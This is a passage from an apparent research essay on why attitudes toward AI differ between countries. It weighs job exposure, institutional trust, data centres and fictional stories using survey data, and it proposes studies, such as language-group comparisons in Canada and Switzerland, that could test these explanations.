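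But wealth cannot explain why Americans are more concerned than South Koreans, who are also rich, or why Singapore is both very rich and optimistic. Nor are people in richer countries more worried in every survey. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) used World Values Survey data to group 24 countries by their people's values and social position. Among people with an opinion, 66% in a group of Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco thought AI was good for humanity, compared with 61% in a mostly rich group that included the United States, Japan and Sweden, and 57% in a group that included Kenya, Pakistan and Peru. GlobeScan found that only 12% of young people in Japan, 16% in the Netherlands and 18% in Sweden called the dangers of AI very serious, compared with 40% in India.

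Job prospects explain some of the differences between individuals. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) compared users' fears for their own jobs with the share of each job's tasks for which people use Claude. For every 10-percentage-point increase in this exposure, the share of users who felt threatened rose by 1.3 percentage points. People early in their careers were more worried than senior workers. The figures come from the same interviews with Claude users about their hopes and concerns, and Claude inferred many of their occupations from what they said. *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (2024) also fits this explanation. It surveyed workers in nine countries and found that Americans were the most pessimistic about automation.

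Even so, few Americans seemed to fear for their own jobs. In the Boston Fed's *Shaping the Future of Work*, only 5% of workers in December 2024 were worried about losing their jobs to AI. *What workers are saying about AI*, by Young and Mendez, likewise found that most American workers did not expect to lose their jobs to AI, though they thought owners and executives would gain the most from it. Resentment about who benefits may therefore explain more of Americans' attitudes toward AI than fear of losing their jobs.

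The publics that expect the most disruption from AI are not always the most pessimistic about it. In Ipsos's 2023 survey, workers in Southeast Asia were the most likely to expect AI to disrupt their jobs and those in Northern Europe the least, with differences of up to 50 points, yet optimism was much higher in the Global South. *Beyond the machine* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026) found a similar pattern when 2,195 Japanese and 1,040 British people answered the same questions. The Japanese were more inclined to think AI would replace them but trusted it more, and within Japan those who expected to be replaced trusted it more than others did. Pickering and colleagues suggest that a country short of workers may see automation as a necessity. People's attitudes to AI probably depend more on what they expect to happen after a machine takes over their work than on whether they expect it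 to take over.

Chinese commentators also attribute the country's optimism about AI to circumstances. Wei, a former correspondent for state television, cites a survey in which the share of Chinese respondents worried about AI taking jobs fell from 60.5% to 39% in 2025. Respondents worried more that relying on AI would weaken their own abilities. Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026) offers practical benefits in daily life, stronger legal safeguards and a society used to rapid change as possible explanations. Neither Wei nor Xinhua mentions films. However, Xinhua is the state news agency and has an obvious interest in crediting Chinese law and progress. Young Chinese people have also had trouble finding work in recent years, which makes good job prospects a less likely explanation for their calm.

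Wei adds that 87% of people in China trust AI, compared with 32% in the United States. This difference can't explain the gap, because trusting AI is almost the same as having a favourable attitude to it. Trust in governments, scientists and companies is a more plausible explanation. It was associated with more favourable views of AI in 17 of the 20 economies in Rice and Wu's study, and trust in business leaders had the strongest association.

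A cause can predict individual attitudes very well, however, and still explain none of the difference between two countries. On a scale from 1 to 7, the Japanese in Pickering and colleagues' survey trusted AI by 0.93 points more than the British did. The calculation below multiplies each difference in trust by the extra trust in AI that goes with one point of it among the Japanese:

| Trust in | Japanese average minus British average | Extra trust in AI per point | Contribution to the gap |
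|---|---|---|---|
| Government | +0.51 | 0.15 | +0.08 |
| University scientists | −0.57 | 0.29 | −0.17 |
| Other people | −0.40 | 0.11 | −0.04 |

Together these come to about −0.14, so based on trust in institutions alone, the Japanese should have trusted AI slightly less than the British. Using the British figures for extra trust per point, the total is about −0.04. For the United States and South Korea, the gap grew from 22 points to 35 when Rice and Wu compared people with similar levels of trust, education, religiousness and science news use, and similar views of science. General trust in institutions does not seem to explain the gap for either pair of countries, though trust in particular regulators or AI companies might work better.

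The remaining rival explanation is direct experience of AI's harms. In a survey of nearly 14,000 people in nine countries by the pollster Mandate, described in Social Europe, half of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI was already having a negative effect on society, against 35% in continental Europe. The survey also found that 63% of Americans thought a data centre next door would be bad news, two to three times the share in European countries. Data centres use a lot of land and electricity, and Americans live near more of them. But Britons are almost as negative about AI without a building boom on that scale, and American concern had reached its present level by 2023, before most of the big local disputes. Data centres may have given Americans a new reason to dislike AI without increasing the number who do.

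### Anxious societies and national averages

Dark stories could be a result of fear as well as a cause. A studio that expects its audience to be uneasy about computers has good reason to make the computer the villain, and an editor who knows which headlines readers click on will print more like them. North American newspapers are more negative than others about most subjects, as one would expect if they were serving a gloomy public. But Hollywood earns much of its money abroad, so its films are an imperfect guide to what worries Americans.

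If alarming coverage and public concern both rose in the spring of 2023, an annual poll cannot show which rose first. Researchers could find out by comparing weekly polls with a weekly count of articles. They could also use differences in release dates, if the same film opened in one country several months before another for commercial reasons and pollsters asked people in both countries about AI in between.

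The rival explanations also leave cause and effect unclear. In Mandate's survey, 65% of Spaniards used a chatbot every week, compared with 47% of Americans and 37% of Britons. As with Gallup's frequent users, using AI may reduce worry, or less worried people may use it more. People who already dislike AI will also be quicker to object to a data centre.

National averages can also mislead about individuals. Poushter and colleagues found that in many countries, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to be mainly excited about it. In South Korea, 39% of them were, against 19% of those who had heard a little. Across countries, though, awareness is highest in the rich ones, where people tend to be more concerned. Anyone who looked only at the averages might therefore conclude that learning about AI makes people worried. Treating a pattern among groups as if it held among the individuals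 in them is known as the ecological fallacy.

Flanders and Nungsari's results are an even clearer example of how patterns between countries can differ from patterns within them. In most of the countries they studied, people who thought science was making the world better were more favourable to AI, and no other answer predicted opinions of AI as well. Yet the group of countries with the least faith in science, which included Bangladesh and Egypt, was the most favourable to AI. Similarly, finding more worry about AI in countries with darker films would not show that the people who watch those films are the worried ones.

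### Studies that could decide the matter

Comparing language groups within one country removes many of the rival causes, because the groups share a national government and much of an economy but follow different media. Leger's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of 1,518 Canadians, allows a rough check of the prediction that English-speaking Canadians are more afraid than Quebecers:

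| Share who agreed | Quebec | Ontario | Lowest and highest elsewhere in Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tools are bad for society | 33% | 35% | 34–42% |
| AI tools are good for society | 37% | 33% | 25–40% |
| The prospect of having them in our lives is scary | 63% | 71% | 57–72% |
| They threaten human jobs | 74% | 79% | 74–86% |

Quebecers were a little less negative than Ontarians in every row, as the story explanation predicts. But the differences are small, and only the one in the third row is clearly larger than chance would produce. Quebecers were no less scared than people in British Columbia and more scared than Albertans, most of whom speak English. If language made as much difference within Canada as it seems to make between Britain and Spain, the gap should have been much wider.

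The check is imperfect because some Quebecers speak English at home and many French speakers watch dubbed Hollywood films. It therefore tests the influence of English-language news better than that of films. A better study would group people by the language of the news they follow and ask what they watch.

Researchers can compare German, French and Italian speakers in Switzerland, where surveys already sample the language regions separately. gfs.bern's *Étude du recours à l'IA dans la communication des autorités* (2025), a survey about the authorities' use of AI, covered 698 people in the German-speaking region, 248 in the French-speaking region and 57 in Italian-speaking Ticino. With groups of that size, German and French speakers would have to differ by about 7 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Detecting a 3-point difference reliably would take more than 4,000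 people in each group. Unlike most opinion polls, Wissenschaftsbarometer Schweiz (2025) asks the same people how often they encounter science in films and series and what they think of AI.

The most informative study would measure exposure to stories and attitudes to AI with the same questions in many countries. Researchers could then compare Americans and South Koreans who see the same number of dark stories. If the gap fell from 34 points to 30, differences in exposure would account for about 4 points, leaving aside any indirect effects. Rice and Wu's study comes closest so far. After adjusting for the other factors, they found that each step up a four-step scale of how often people saw science news went with a 1.7-point rise in the share who called AI good for society. The effect was tiny, and the opposite of what people who blame the news would expect. But science news in early 2020 differed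 from warnings about extinction, and the survey had no question about films.

Experiments could also include more than one country. The Indeed Hiring Lab worked with the Bank of Japan, the Bank of Korea and another partner to run surveys and randomised experiments on what full-time workers in Japan and the United States expect from AI. Researchers could test films in the same way. To follow slower changes, pollsters would have to repeat the same questions for years, and GovAI lists the lack of high-quality tracking studies among the main gaps in research on public opinion of AI.
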